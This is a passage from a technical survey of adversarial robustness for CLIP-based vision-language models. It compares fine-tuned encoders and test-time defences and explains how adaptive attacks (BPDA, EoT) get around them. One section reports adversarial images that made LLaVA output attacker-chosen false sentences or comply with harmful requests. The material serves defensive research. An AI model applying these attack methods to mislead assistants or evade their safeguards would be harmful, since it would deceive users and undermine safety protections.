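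The gain came with a large loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, tried to limit this loss with a method called PMG-AFT. They kept a frozen copy of the original CLIP and penalised the new model for disagreeing with it. With $p_0$ for the original model's class probabilities and $D$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, the loss has the form

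$$L_{\text{PMG}} = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \lambda_1 D\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_0(x')\big) + \lambda_2 D\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

The last term penalises the new model for responding differently to an attacked image and its clean version. The middle term trains the new model to match the original model's prediction on the attacked image, which the attack may already have disturbed. Even so, when Wang and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, robust accuracy on 15 other datasets was 4.99 points higher than with the previous best method, and clean accuracy was 8.72 points higher.

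FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), from Schlarmann and colleagues, needs neither labels nor texts. With $\phi_0$ for the original image encoder, its loss is

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \|\phi_\theta(x')-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The attack moves an image's embedding away from the one the original CLIP gave it, and training moves it back. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would map each clean image, and every attacked version of it within the budget, to the clean image's original embedding.

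The earlier example with "apple" and "pear" shows how the losses differ. The clean image had the embedding (0.28, 0.24, 0.93). Suppose that fine-tuning moves the attacked image to (0.60, 0.10, 0.79). TeCoA's loss is then practically zero, because the image is much more similar to "apple" than to "pear". But the image's similarity to a third text, with embedding (0, 0, 1), has fallen from 0.93 to 0.79. This drop doesn't affect TeCoA's loss because the third text is not on its list. FARE's loss at the same point is about 0.14, and it reaches zero only when the embedding returns to (0.28, 0.24, 0.93).

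### What the best encoders achieve

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that CLIP should not be trained on labelled classes. Their method, AdvFLYP, trains it on a million image-caption pairs from the web, using CLIP's original contrastive loss but replacing clean images with attacked ones. A fuller version adds PMG-AFT's penalties and a penalty on shifts in the image embedding.

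AdvFLYP was compared with earlier methods, which were retrained on ImageNet from released code. The backbone was ViT-B/32. AdvFLYP was trained against two-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 1/255, and the test used the full AutoAttack suite at the same budget. The figures are averages over 14 datasets other than ImageNet.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
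| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 33.89% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP, fuller version | 55.84% | 37.74% |

FARE keeps the most clean accuracy but gains much less robustness than TeCoA. This might be expected, because FARE's loss rewards staying close to the original encoder.

Robustness results for TGA-ZSR are unusually inconsistent. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced the method, which trains the encoder to keep attending to the image regions that correspond to the class text. In that paper's main test, TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy was 23.84 points higher than FARE's. In Xing and colleagues' test, it kept 37.93% accuracy against ten steps of PGD, better than TeCoA, but almost none against AutoAttack. That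 pattern usually indicates gradient masking. However, another 2026 comparison, which used two of AutoAttack's four attacks, measured 29.32% for TGA-ZSR at twice the budget. Either the other two attacks break the method or the two groups ran it differently.

Dong and colleagues report the highest AutoAttack figure at this budget, again with ViT-B/32 and ImageNet training: 42.72% robust and 62.14% clean accuracy, averaged over 15 datasets that include ImageNet. TeCoA scored 37.62% in their test but 32.17% in Xing and colleagues', so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. Each group's best method gains between five and six points over its own TeCoA baseline. Three years of work have therefore improved modestly on the robustness of TeCoA, the first method, and recovered much of the clean accuracy it lost. When an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 1/255, the best of these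 encoders still misclassifies more than half of the images on average.

Larger encoders do better, though in Dong and colleagues' test the gain was mostly in clean accuracy. Moving from ViT-B to ViT-L raised TeCoA's clean accuracy from 52.62% to 66.39% and its robust accuracy from 37.62% to 38.43%.

### Tuning a prompt and leaving the encoders alone

Adversarial prompt tuning leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. The developer adds a small set of trainable numbers to the model's input and optimises only those, under the same min-max objective. A visual prompt accompanies the image, while a text prompt replaces the fixed words around the class name, such as "a photo of a". Because the weights don't change, one copy of CLIP can serve several prompts, and removing the prompt restores the original model.

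Mao and colleagues tried both visual prompts and full fine-tuning in 2022. Prompts worked better than fine-tuning when the training loss did not use text, but worse when it did. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) notes a practical drawback of these early visual prompts, whose robustness on new datasets depended on tuning with a large general dataset, such as the whole of ImageNet.

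Prompt tuning takes less compute than fine-tuning but gives less robustness. Dong and colleagues ran both with the same losses. At 1/255, TeCoA reached 51.00% clean and 30.26% AutoAttack accuracy with prompt tuning, against 52.62% and 37.62% with fine-tuning. The gap in clean accuracy widens with the perturbation budget. With training and testing at 4/255, prompt tuning gave 26.78% clean and 7.19% robust accuracy, and fine-tuning gave 37.67% and 12.96%. Freezing the weights evidently does not protect clean accuracy, because the tuned prompt is also used with clean images.

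### Why clean accuracy falls

Some of the lost accuracy comes from fine-tuning itself. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on unaltered TinyImageNet images, accuracy improved on TinyImageNet but fell on the other datasets because the model had overfitted to the new classes. Adversarial fine-tuning moved the weights further from their starting point than ordinary fine-tuning did, and accuracy on the other datasets fell more.

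Schlarmann and colleagues trace TeCoA's performance losses to two gaps in its objective. The objective uses only ImageNet's class texts, so it may distort how images relate to other texts. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the embedding, so lengths can drift during training, which harms assistants such as LLaVA. Xing and colleagues add that cross-entropy pulls every picture of a dog towards the same sentence, whereas CLIP's original training paired each picture with its own caption.

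Better training objectives can repair these faults, but some loss of clean accuracy probably comes with robustness itself. A robust encoder has to give nearly the same embedding to an image and to every altered version within the budget, so it cannot rely on details that such small changes could erase or imitate. FARE has neither of TeCoA's two gaps, but its clean accuracy still falls as the training budget grows. With ViT-L/14, average clean accuracy over 13 datasets was 73.1% for the original CLIP, 67.0% after FARE training at 2/255 and 61.1% at 4/255.

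The average covers large differences between datasets. After FARE training at 2/255, accuracy rose slightly on the general objects of Caltech101, from 83.3% to 84.8%, but fell from 62.6% to 25.4% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

### How recent methods win some of it back

Xing and colleagues tested AdvFLYP's two penalties in an ablation, which adds or removes one component at a time. Penalising changes in the predictions raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.94% to 37.40% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Penalising shifts in the embedding raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50% and left robustness unchanged.

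Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, ask which shifts of the embedding matter. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, let $r_0(x)$ be the original embedding of a clean image and $r_\theta(x')$ the new embedding of its attacked version. The shift is $\Delta r = r_\theta(x') - r_0(x)$, and the image's similarity to a text with embedding $s(t)$ changes by exactly $\langle s(t), \Delta r\rangle$. The shift does no harm if it is at right angles to the embedding of every text a user might try, but it could change an answer if it lies along the line between the embeddings of "wolf" and "husky".

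Most penalties of this kind can be written, at least approximately, as

$$\Delta r^\top M\, \Delta r$$

where the matrix $M$ sets the price of moving in each direction. For FARE's loss on scaled embeddings, $M$ is the identity matrix, so every direction costs the same and much of the penalty falls on harmless shifts. Matching the original model's predictions puts the price on differences between pairs of listed texts, weighted by how probable the original model finds both. Directions that separate texts outside the list may cost nothing.

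Cui and colleagues' method, TRAG, gets its prices from the text encoder. It makes tiny changes to the input of that encoder for each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names and measures which way the text embedding moves. These directions stand in for the meanings a future user might care about. For class name $j$ with $n_j$ tokens, let $J_j$ be the matrix of those responses and $\pi_j(x)$ the probability that the original CLIP gives the name for the clean image. Then

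$$M_x \propto \sum_j \pi_j(x)\left(\frac{J_jJ_j^\top}{n_j}\right)^{1/2}$$

TRAG adds this penalty to TeCoA's loss. Cui and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at four budgets. They tested each encoder on 16 datasets at the same budget used to train it, using two 20-step APGD attacks. The original CLIP had a clean accuracy of 65.60% on the same datasets.

| Training and test budget | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust | TRAG, clean | TRAG, robust |
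|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.31% | 38.43% | 63.66% | 44.39% |
| 2/255 | 49.20% | 26.33% | 59.60% | 35.09% |
| 3/255 | 42.87% | 18.87% | 56.35% | 28.12% |
| 4/255 | 37.45% | 13.95% | 54.55% | 22.18% |

TRAG loses about two points of average clean accuracy at 1/255 and about eleven at 4/255. These averages slightly understate the loss on unseen datasets, because the 16 test sets include ImageNet, whose labels TRAG was trained on. At 2/255, TRAG's clean accuracy on ImageNet is nine points higher than the original CLIP's, but over the other 15 datasets it is 58.8%, against 65.9% for the original.

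Most of TRAG's robustness advantage over FARE comes from using labels and an embedding penalty together, and only a small part comes from its matrix. When Cui and colleagues replaced the matrix with the identity matrix and kept the rest of the training the same, they got 58.69% clean accuracy and 34.44% robust accuracy at 2/255, compared with 57.09% and 29.34% for FARE.

Dong and colleagues change the attack used in training. Their method arranges classes in a tree, with "wolf" under "canine" and "canine" under "mammal", and attacks the image at several levels of the tree at once. It places the embeddings in a curved (hyperbolic) space, with general classes near the centre and specific ones near the edge. At 1/255 its clean accuracy was 62.14%, only 2.8 points below the original CLIP in the same test. At 4/255 its advantage over TeCoA had almost disappeared, with clean accuracy of 38.75%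 against 37.67%.

Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle for small encoders. Cui and colleagues trained TRAG in about four hours on two consumer graphics cards, roughly as long as TeCoA took.

### Does the robustness transfer to other datasets?

The averages above already test this claim in one sense, since the encoders were trained on ImageNet or web images and then classified aircraft, flowers and textures without further training. Robustness carries over, but very unevenly. Schlarmann and colleagues tested ViT-L/14 with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 100 steps of each of two APGD attacks. The encoder trained with FARE at the same budget had 90.1% accuracy under attack on STL-10, whose ten classes of animals and vehicles resemble ImageNet's, but 26.0% on car models, 6.2% on satellite images and 5.9% on aircraft models.

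PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, hardly measures robustness in this test. FARE's encoder for 4/255 scored 50.0% on the clean images and 50.2% under attack at both budgets, about the same as a useless model that gives every image the same answer, attacked or not. Excluding PCAM reduces FARE's average lead over TeCoA at 4/255 from 0.5 points to less than 0.1.

Xing and colleagues attacked PMG-AFT, which had trained on ImageNet, and their own AdvFLYP, which had not, with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. PMG-AFT had the higher robust accuracy on ImageNet, at 39.42% to AdvFLYP's 31.15%. But AdvFLYP led by 0.3 to 1.5 points on each of four other datasets with ImageNet-style classes but different images, including sketches and artistic renditions. PMG-AFT's large lead was therefore specific to ImageNet's own images, which suggests that robust accuracy on the training dataset is a poor guide to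 robustness on other datasets.

### Misleading labels and naturally difficult photographs

Training CLIP against small pixel changes does not protect it from other kinds of misleading image, and may make it more vulnerable to them. In Jia and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the versions of CLIP trained this way did worse than ordinary CLIP on objects with misleading written labels.

ImageNet-A is a collection of natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Its images were selected because an earlier model misclassified every one. In Xing and colleagues' tests with ViT-B/32 and no attack, the original CLIP labelled 29.71% of them correctly, compared with 12.32% for PMG-AFT's encoder and 13.32% for AdvFLYP's. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, accuracy fell from 33.28% to about 22% for both.

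These losses are proportionally far larger than those on ordinary test sets. A plausible reason is that CLIP scores the right class only slightly above the others on difficult photographs, so even a small loss of detail in the embedding can make it choose the wrong one. Difficult photographs are far more common in ordinary use than attacked ones, so this may be the most important drawback of adversarial training for many applications.

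### Does a robust encoder protect an assistant built on it?

Schlarmann and colleagues put a hardened encoder into LLaVA, an assistant that answers questions about pictures, and tried to make it output a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as false medical news. They used six target sentences with 25 images each, ran 10,000 attack steps per image, and counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the exact sentence.

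All 150 attempts against the original encoder succeeded, even at 2/255. Against TeCoA or FARE trained at 4/255, none succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255. Against FARE trained at 2/255, three of 150 attempts succeeded at 4/255. This is strong protection against a specific threat, although zero successes in 150 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The attack was much less successful when limited to 500 steps, so a test that stopped there would have overstated the safety of any encoder.

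An attacker does much better when any wrong answer counts as success. With FARE's encoder for 4/255, attacks at that budget cut LLaVA's accuracy on a standard set of questions about pictures from 68.3% to 30.5%. With the original encoder, accuracy fell to zero.

Attackers who know only the public CLIP are less of a threat to a model with a hardened encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial images using OpenFlamingo with its original encoder, then tested them on LLaVA. LLaVA's captioning score, which measures similarity to human-written captions, was 25.5 with the original encoder and 108.8 with the FARE encoder trained for perturbations of up to 4/255. This protection would weaken if the hardened encoder became the standard one, because attackers could then download it and attack it directly.

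Schlarmann and colleagues also tested images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests, at budgets far above the training budget. Without an attack, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests using the original encoder and 13 using FARE's. The counts rose to 24 and 15 at 16/255, and to 36 and 23 at 64/255. FARE's encoder prevents much of the extra compliance caused by the attack, but it doesn't reduce LLaVA's compliance when there is no attack. The researchers call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

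An encoder's classification performance does not predict how well it works in an assistant. Cui and colleagues put seven ViT-L/14 encoders, all adversarially trained on ImageNet at 2/255, into LLaVA and tested them against attacks with the same budget. The seven include QT-AFT and AGFT. QT-AFT, the method of *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, combines FARE's idea with detailed captions of the training images. AGFT, an earlier method from Cui and colleagues' group, replaces the correct label with a softened form of the original model's predictions.

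| Encoder | Robust accuracy in classification | LLaVA caption score, clean | LLaVA caption score, under a series of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 39.99% | 101.94 | 40.41 |
| PMG-AFT | 43.40% | 93.12 | 35.78 |
| TGA-ZSR | 40.34% | 100.14 | 42.12 |
| AGFT | 46.78% | 102.91 | 38.43 |
| FARE | 45.03% | 115.67 | 70.05 |
| QT-AFT | 45.36% | 117.91 | 71.31 |
| TRAG | 49.54% | 116.15 | 73.47 |

AGFT beats FARE at classification but does far worse in the LLaVA assistant. The three encoders with high caption scores were all trained with a penalty for changing the embedding itself. TeCoA, PMG-AFT and AGFT were trained only to get class predictions right, and TGA-ZSR was also trained to preserve the original model's attention. LLaVA's language model was trained on the original CLIP's embeddings, so it can more easily use an encoder that stays close to them. Tests on assistants are therefore a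 better guide than classification scores for choosing an assistant's encoder.

Adversarially training CLIP's image encoder also makes LLaVA more likely to report objects that are not in the picture. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this on a benchmark where higher scores are better, and LLaVA scored 84.5 with the original encoder, 76.3 with FARE trained at 4/255 and 72.2 with TeCoA trained at 4/255.

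### Hardening the text encoder

Most of the methods above leave CLIP's text encoder unchanged, and so as vulnerable to misspellings as before. The method from Dong and colleagues also trains that encoder's final layer on slightly perturbed text. Its average accuracy under a text attack called BERT-Attack was 41.78%, against 36.22% for TeCoA. Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed LEAF (Levenshtein efficient adversarial fine-tuning) to harden the text encoder against changed characters. The loss is FARE's with text in place of images. With $\psi_0$ for the original text encoder, $S$ for a caption and $S'$ for a version with at most $k$ edited characters,

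$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{S}\;\max_{d_{\mathrm{Lev}}(S,S')\le k}\;\|\psi_\theta(S')-\psi_0(S)\|_2^2$$

Because the loss keeps the new text embeddings near the old ones, a developer can train the two encoders separately and then combine them.

Training has to attack every caption in every batch, so the attack needs to be fast. The Charmer search described earlier took 118 seconds for a batch of 128 captions. LEAF puts a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position where the loss is highest, and tries 50 random characters there. This takes about three seconds. After one pass of training, ViT-B/32 had 59.8% accuracy under attack on AG-News articles with LEAF's method and 60.2% with Charmer.

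The main experiment used 80,000 captions, 30 passes and one edit per caption. In a ViT-L/14 model that already had FARE's image encoder, it raised accuracy on AG-News after a one-character change from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training on random edits, rather than edits chosen by an attack, gave 9.9 points, more than half of that gain.

Adversarially training CLIP's text encoder can reduce image classification accuracy, because CLIP classifies images by comparing them with the text encoder's output. If training allows every possible edit, some edits turn one word into another, and the encoder learns to treat "boat" and "goat" as the same. With these unrestricted edits, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore ruled out edits that create a new English word, which kept most of the image accuracy and nearly all of the gain on misspelt text.

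## Do defences added at test time hold against an attacker who knows of them?

A test-time defence keeps CLIP's original weights and changes the image, the text prompt or the image's embedding each time CLIP makes a prediction. It needs little or no training, and the user can switch it off. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the weights before deployment and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Papers on test-time defences often report far higher robust accuracy than fine-tuning has reached, but they usually measure it on images that the attacker prepared against CLIP without the defence.

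### Counterattacking the image

Xing and colleagues based their defence, test-time counterattacks (TTC), on how attacked images respond to random noise. Weak noise moved an image's embedding less if PGD had already altered the image, an effect they call "false stability". They explain informally that PGD has pushed the image far in the directions to which the encoder responds most, and random noise has almost no component in those directions. Stronger noise moves the embedding of an attacked image disproportionately far.

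TTC measures how far the embedding moves, relative to its length, when every pixel value receives random noise $n$ of up to 4/255:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

It then proceeds as follows:

1. If $\rho(x)$ is 0.2 or more, assume that the image is clean and classify the noisy copy.
2. If $\rho(x)$ is below 0.2, run a few steps of PGD to find a change $\delta$, also of up to 4/255, that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it is now.
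3. Average the changes found after each step, giving most weight to the last, and add the result to the image.
4. Classify the new image.

In the counterattack, the defender runs the label-free attack on the embedding described earlier. The weight on step $j$ is proportional to $e^{2j}$, so with two steps the last one gets 87% of the weight. The counterattack moves the embedding away from where the attacker put it, but not specifically towards the right class.

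On 16 datasets, TTC raised average accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 1/255 from 2.70% to 39.17%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. Random noise alone gave 3.86%. For attacks at 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five counterattack steps and reached 20.63% accuracy, but clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.69% to 34.00%. They acknowledge that the right number of steps is hard to choose when the user doesn't know how strong an attack will be.

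In the same test at 1/255, the fine-tuned TeCoA encoder scored 26.54%, nearly 13 points below TTC, but the two defences faced different attacks. The attacker used TeCoA's exact weights to prepare images for it, but used CLIP's weights for TTC and ignored the counterattack. The gap is therefore no evidence that TTC is more robust than TeCoA.

### Tuning the prompt for each image

Robust test-time prompt tuning (R-TPT), a method from 2025, adjusts the text prompt for each image. It relies on the entropy of CLIP's prediction,

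$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

which is low when CLIP strongly favours one class. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 if both have a probability of 50%, and 0.33 if the split is 90% to 10%.

R-TPT makes many altered copies of the image and selects those whose predictions have low entropy. It changes a few numbers in the text prompt to make the predictions more certain, then combines the predictions for the copies, giving more weight to copies whose embeddings have close neighbours among the others. The method relies on some alterations disrupting the attacker's changes, and on the copies where this happens agreeing with each other.

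*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) tested R-TPT with 64 copies per image and one step of prompt tuning. Across 13 datasets, R-TPT averaged 33.05% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, compared with 19.74% for TTC. The attacker again prepared the images against CLIP alone. R-TPT took 916 seconds to process 1,000 images, compared with 21 seconds for TTC and 4 seconds for undefended CLIP. Su and Balogh point out that a prediction can be confident but wrong, and that misclassified copies can have embeddings close to each other. An attacker who knew about R-TPT could try to produce these conditions.

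### Correcting the embedding with altered copies

Other defences change the embedding directly and need no gradients. An earlier method called AOM adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their embeddings. The average, called the anchor, tends to lie closer to the right class than the original embedding does, because noise disrupts the attacker's finely tuned changes more than it disrupts the visible object. AOM then moves the original embedding slightly past the anchor.

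AOM uses the same amount of noise for every image. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, found that stronger attacks need more noise, but that more noise lowers clean accuracy. Their defence therefore chooses an amount for each image. It adds weak noise (standard deviation 0.02) to one copy and stronger noise (0.05) to another, and measures the distances $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$ by which the embedding moves. The relative increase sets the noise level $\sigma$ for the anchor:

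$$r(x) = \frac{d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}},\qquad \sigma(x) = 0.03 + 0.042\,r(x)$$

With all embeddings scaled to length 1, write $f$ for the image's embedding and $a$ for the average embedding of ten copies with noise level $\sigma(x)$. The corrected embedding is

$$f' = f + 2\,(a - f)$$

so the anchor ends up halfway between the old embedding and the new one.

ReACT-CLIP uses a separate check to decide whether to correct an image's embedding. It slightly shifts, blurs and recolours a copy of the image, then computes $J(x)$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between CLIP's predictions for the copy and the original, which is zero if the predictions are identical. It corrects the embedding only if $r(x)+J(x)$ is at least 0.7.

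Suppose a clean image's embedding moves by 0.10 under weak noise and 0.14 under stronger noise. Then $r$ is 0.4, and if $J$ is 0.05, $r + J$ is 0.45, so the defence leaves the image unchanged. If an attacked image's embedding moves by 0.10 and 0.30 under the same two noises, $r$ is 2 and the defence uses a noise level of 0.114. In the earlier example, an attack moved an apple's embedding to (0.2505, 0.2695, 0.93), closer to "pear". If the anchor is (0.262, 0.258, 0.93), the two classes are almost tied there. Moving the attacked embedding twice as far as the anchor, in the same direction, gives (0.2735, 0.2465, 0.93), where the probability of "apple" is about 94%.

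Su and Balogh's own defence, ATAC (augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction), replaces the noise with a flip and four rotations, and measures how each transformation shifts the embedding. The shifts tend to line up for attacked images but point in scattered directions for clean ones. If the mean cosine between the individual shifts and their average exceeds 0.85, ATAC corrects the embedding along that average.

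Purification, the approach of DiffPure and CLIPure, has the same aim but relies on a model of normal data.

### What the attacker can do about the defence

All these defences depend on traces that ordinary PGD leaves behind. An attacker who knows the defence can look for images that mislead CLIP without leaving them. This is an adaptive attack, and its target is the whole defended system. If $D$ stands for CLIP together with its defence, the attacker solves

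$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(D(x'),y)$$

PGD can also attack a model with the defence in place, as long as it can compute a useful gradient through the defence. Thresholds, random noise and long chains of calculation make this harder. If a defence makes gradients useless but harmful inputs still exist, this is called gradient masking, and a test with plain PGD will overstate the defence's robustness.

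ReACT-CLIP uses a threshold to decide whether to correct an image. A tiny change to the image almost never changes that decision, so the gradient of this step is zero nearly everywhere. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence to get its output but computes the gradient as though the step were a smooth function. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values to the nearest of a few levels, the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. But rounding changes each value only slightly, so the attacker can treat the output as equal to the input and use a gradient of 1. BPDA works less well when a defence has many steps.

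Random noise calls for averaging, known as expectation over transformation (EoT). A gradient computed with one sample of noise may not help against the next sample. The attacker therefore runs the defence $m$ times on the same image and averages:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[L(D_{u}(x'),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_{x'}L(D_{u_i}(x'),y)$$

where $u_i$ is the noise in run $i$. Each step of the attack then takes about $m$ times as long.

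Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published a checklist for testing defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* in 2019. They recommend that anyone who proposes a defence should attack it with full knowledge of how it works, approximate its gradients and average over its randomness where necessary, and keep adding steps until the attack stops improving. They also recommend at least one attack that needs no gradients and one prepared on a different model, since either may succeed where masked gradients make PGD fail. Finally, they advise researchers to publish their code and weights so that others can attack the defence too.

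The checklist includes sanity checks on the attack. An attack that takes many small steps should work better than one that takes a single large step. An attack with access to the model should do better than one without. A larger budget should not reduce the attack's success, and with an unlimited budget the attack should succeed on every image. If a result fails one of these checks, the most likely explanation is a weak attack rather than a strong defence.

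### Nine earlier defences, tested again

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, applied such methods to nine published defences for ordinary image classifiers. "Adaptive" in the title means that the defences adjust to each input. Some of the nine optimised the image before classifying it, and others adjusted the classifier's parameters or internal activations. All but one of the tests used CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For every defence, Croce and colleagues also measured the same classifier's robust accuracy with the defence switched off.

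All nine papers had overstated their robustness, by about 5 to 52 percentage points. Four of the defences made a robust classifier slightly worse, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. The others gave either no improvement or an accuracy well below that of good adversarially trained classifiers. The largest real gain came from a generative model, which raised the accuracy of an undefended classifier from 0.0% to 33.7%, although its developers had reported 69.71%. Predictions took 2 to 518 times as long with the defences as without them. Croce and colleagues concluded that none of the nine significantly improved on static defences, which stay fixed at prediction time.

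One of the nine, Anti-adversary, changes an image to increase the classifier's confidence in its current answer. Its developers reported 79.2% robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues measured 66.6%, the same as for the classifier without the defence. They used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, so they did not have to compute a gradient through the defence.

Even a respected attack can mislead when it is prepared on the undefended model, as happened with SODEF, a defence that adds a layer based on a differential equation. SODEF was originally tested on images made by running AutoAttack on the underlying classifier. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, and the underlying classifier was fairly robust, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. AutoAttack also stops changing an image once the classifier mislabels it. Croce and colleagues instead ran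 APGD on every image, using the same underlying classifier. SODEF's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%, below the underlying classifier's own 53.9%.

The same doubt applies to adding a test-time defence to a fine-tuned CLIP. Xing and colleagues found that TTC raised the FARE encoder's accuracy under attack from 20.00% to 33.85%, but the attack did not take TTC into account. In four of the nine cases Croce and colleagues examined, a better-designed attack turned a reported gain of this kind into a loss.

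### Why ReACT-CLIP does better under stronger attacks

Malik and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD to create adversarial images against undefended CLIP, then tested several defences on those images. The table shows average accuracy on nine datasets. SS-TPT is a newer prompt-tuning method, and MAC is a counterattack method that uses several altered copies of the image.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
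|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 60.12% | 31.45% | 31.33% | 11.44% | 4.07% |
| SS-TPT | 64.18% | 58.10% | 41.14% | 28.12% | 18.23% |
| MAC | 65.23% | 27.94% | 48.64% | 28.48% | 8.95% |
| AOM | 51.86% | 57.60% | 61.07% | 46.73% | 12.63% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 64.59% | 58.99% | 63.67% | 63.37% | 64.25% |

ReACT-CLIP's accuracy is over five points higher when the attacker may change pixel values by up to 16/255 than when the limit is 1/255. AOM scores 61.07% at a limit of 4/255, but only 51.86% with no attack. Neither pair of numbers can be worst-case accuracies, because an attacker allowed larger changes can also make smaller ones or none, so worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the limit.

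Let $B_\varepsilon(x)$ be the set of all images within budget $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and let $q_i(x')$ be the probability that the defended model gives the image $x'$ the true label of test image $i$. (It is a probability because the defence is random.) Worst-case accuracy over $n$ test images is

$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x_i)} q_i(x')$$

A larger budget only adds images to the set, so the minimum cannot rise. The set always includes the original image, so $A(\varepsilon)$ cannot exceed the clean accuracy, $A(0)$.

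An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can submit the image prepared for 1/255. ReACT-CLIP's worst-case accuracy at 16/255 is therefore at most 58.99% on these datasets, apart from sampling error, and may be much lower. Against AOM, an attacker with a budget of 4/255 would cause more mistakes by leaving the images unchanged.

The table measures how well each defence recognises and reverses images made by one kind of attack on CLIP without the defence. A stronger attack pushes the embedding further, which makes it easier to detect. In the paper's main test, with ten steps of PGD on 12 datasets, ReACT-CLIP's check caught 93.24% of attacked images at 1/255, 99.76% at 4/255 and all of them at 16/255. Malik and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy at 1/255 to weak attacks that escape the check.

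The noise formula is also unusually well suited to the test, because Malik and colleagues chose its two constants using ten-step PGD at 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, the same attack and budgets as in their main test. Replacing a fixed noise level with this formula raised accuracy at 16/255 from 10.64% to 60.50%. The defence is evidently good at estimating how far PGD has pushed an image, and Malik and colleagues report that it remains stable at 24/255 and 32/255, which they did not use to set the constants. But an attacker who knew the formula could try to make a badly displaced image look only mildly displaced.

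Stronger attacks on undefended CLIP do not show whether a defence holds against an attacker who knows of it. With attacks made against undefended CLIP at 16/255, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy was 57.19% under ten steps of CW, 58.96% under AutoAttack and 64.25% under 100 steps of PGD. Ten steps of PGD already reduce undefended CLIP's accuracy to almost zero at that budget, so the extra computation is used against a model that already misclassifies almost every image.

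### Correct answers that come from the attack

Malik and colleagues investigated part of this problem. They noticed that an image CLIP had misclassified from the start could receive the right label after an attack followed by a correction. PGD uses the true label to compute its direction, so it pushes the embedding away from the true class even if CLIP had chosen another one. The perturbation therefore contains information about the true label, and a correction that reverses the push can overshoot into the true class.

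To test this explanation, Malik and colleagues applied the corrections of AOM and DefendCLIP, a related defence, to images that CLIP had misclassified. Without an attack, CLIP still misclassified almost all of them. When the same images were attacked before being corrected, CLIP classified up to about two thirds correctly. At the most extreme settings, accuracy "under attack" reached 85.3% at 16/255, although CLIP's clean accuracy on these datasets is only 66.5%. Malik and colleagues call this label leakage. They avoid it by attacking only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly and leaving the others unaltered.

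Their own results with 100 steps of PGD contradict their claims that a defended model cannot be more accurate under attack than on clean data, and that its accuracy cannot rise as the attack gets stronger. Their rule excludes images that undefended CLIP gets wrong, but AOM's correction makes CLIP misclassify many clean images it had classified correctly. Some of those images are probably classified correctly if they are attacked before the correction, because the correction then has something to reverse.

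ATAC's results show a much larger effect of this kind. Its average accuracy on 13 datasets was 80.94% under PGD at 4/255 and 60.20% on clean images. On Country211, a dataset for identifying the country where a photograph was taken, it scored 65.55% under attack and 16.45% without one. Undefended CLIP averages 62.57% on the clean images of the 13 datasets, so at least 18 points of ATAC's score under attack must come from images that CLIP mislabels even without an attack.

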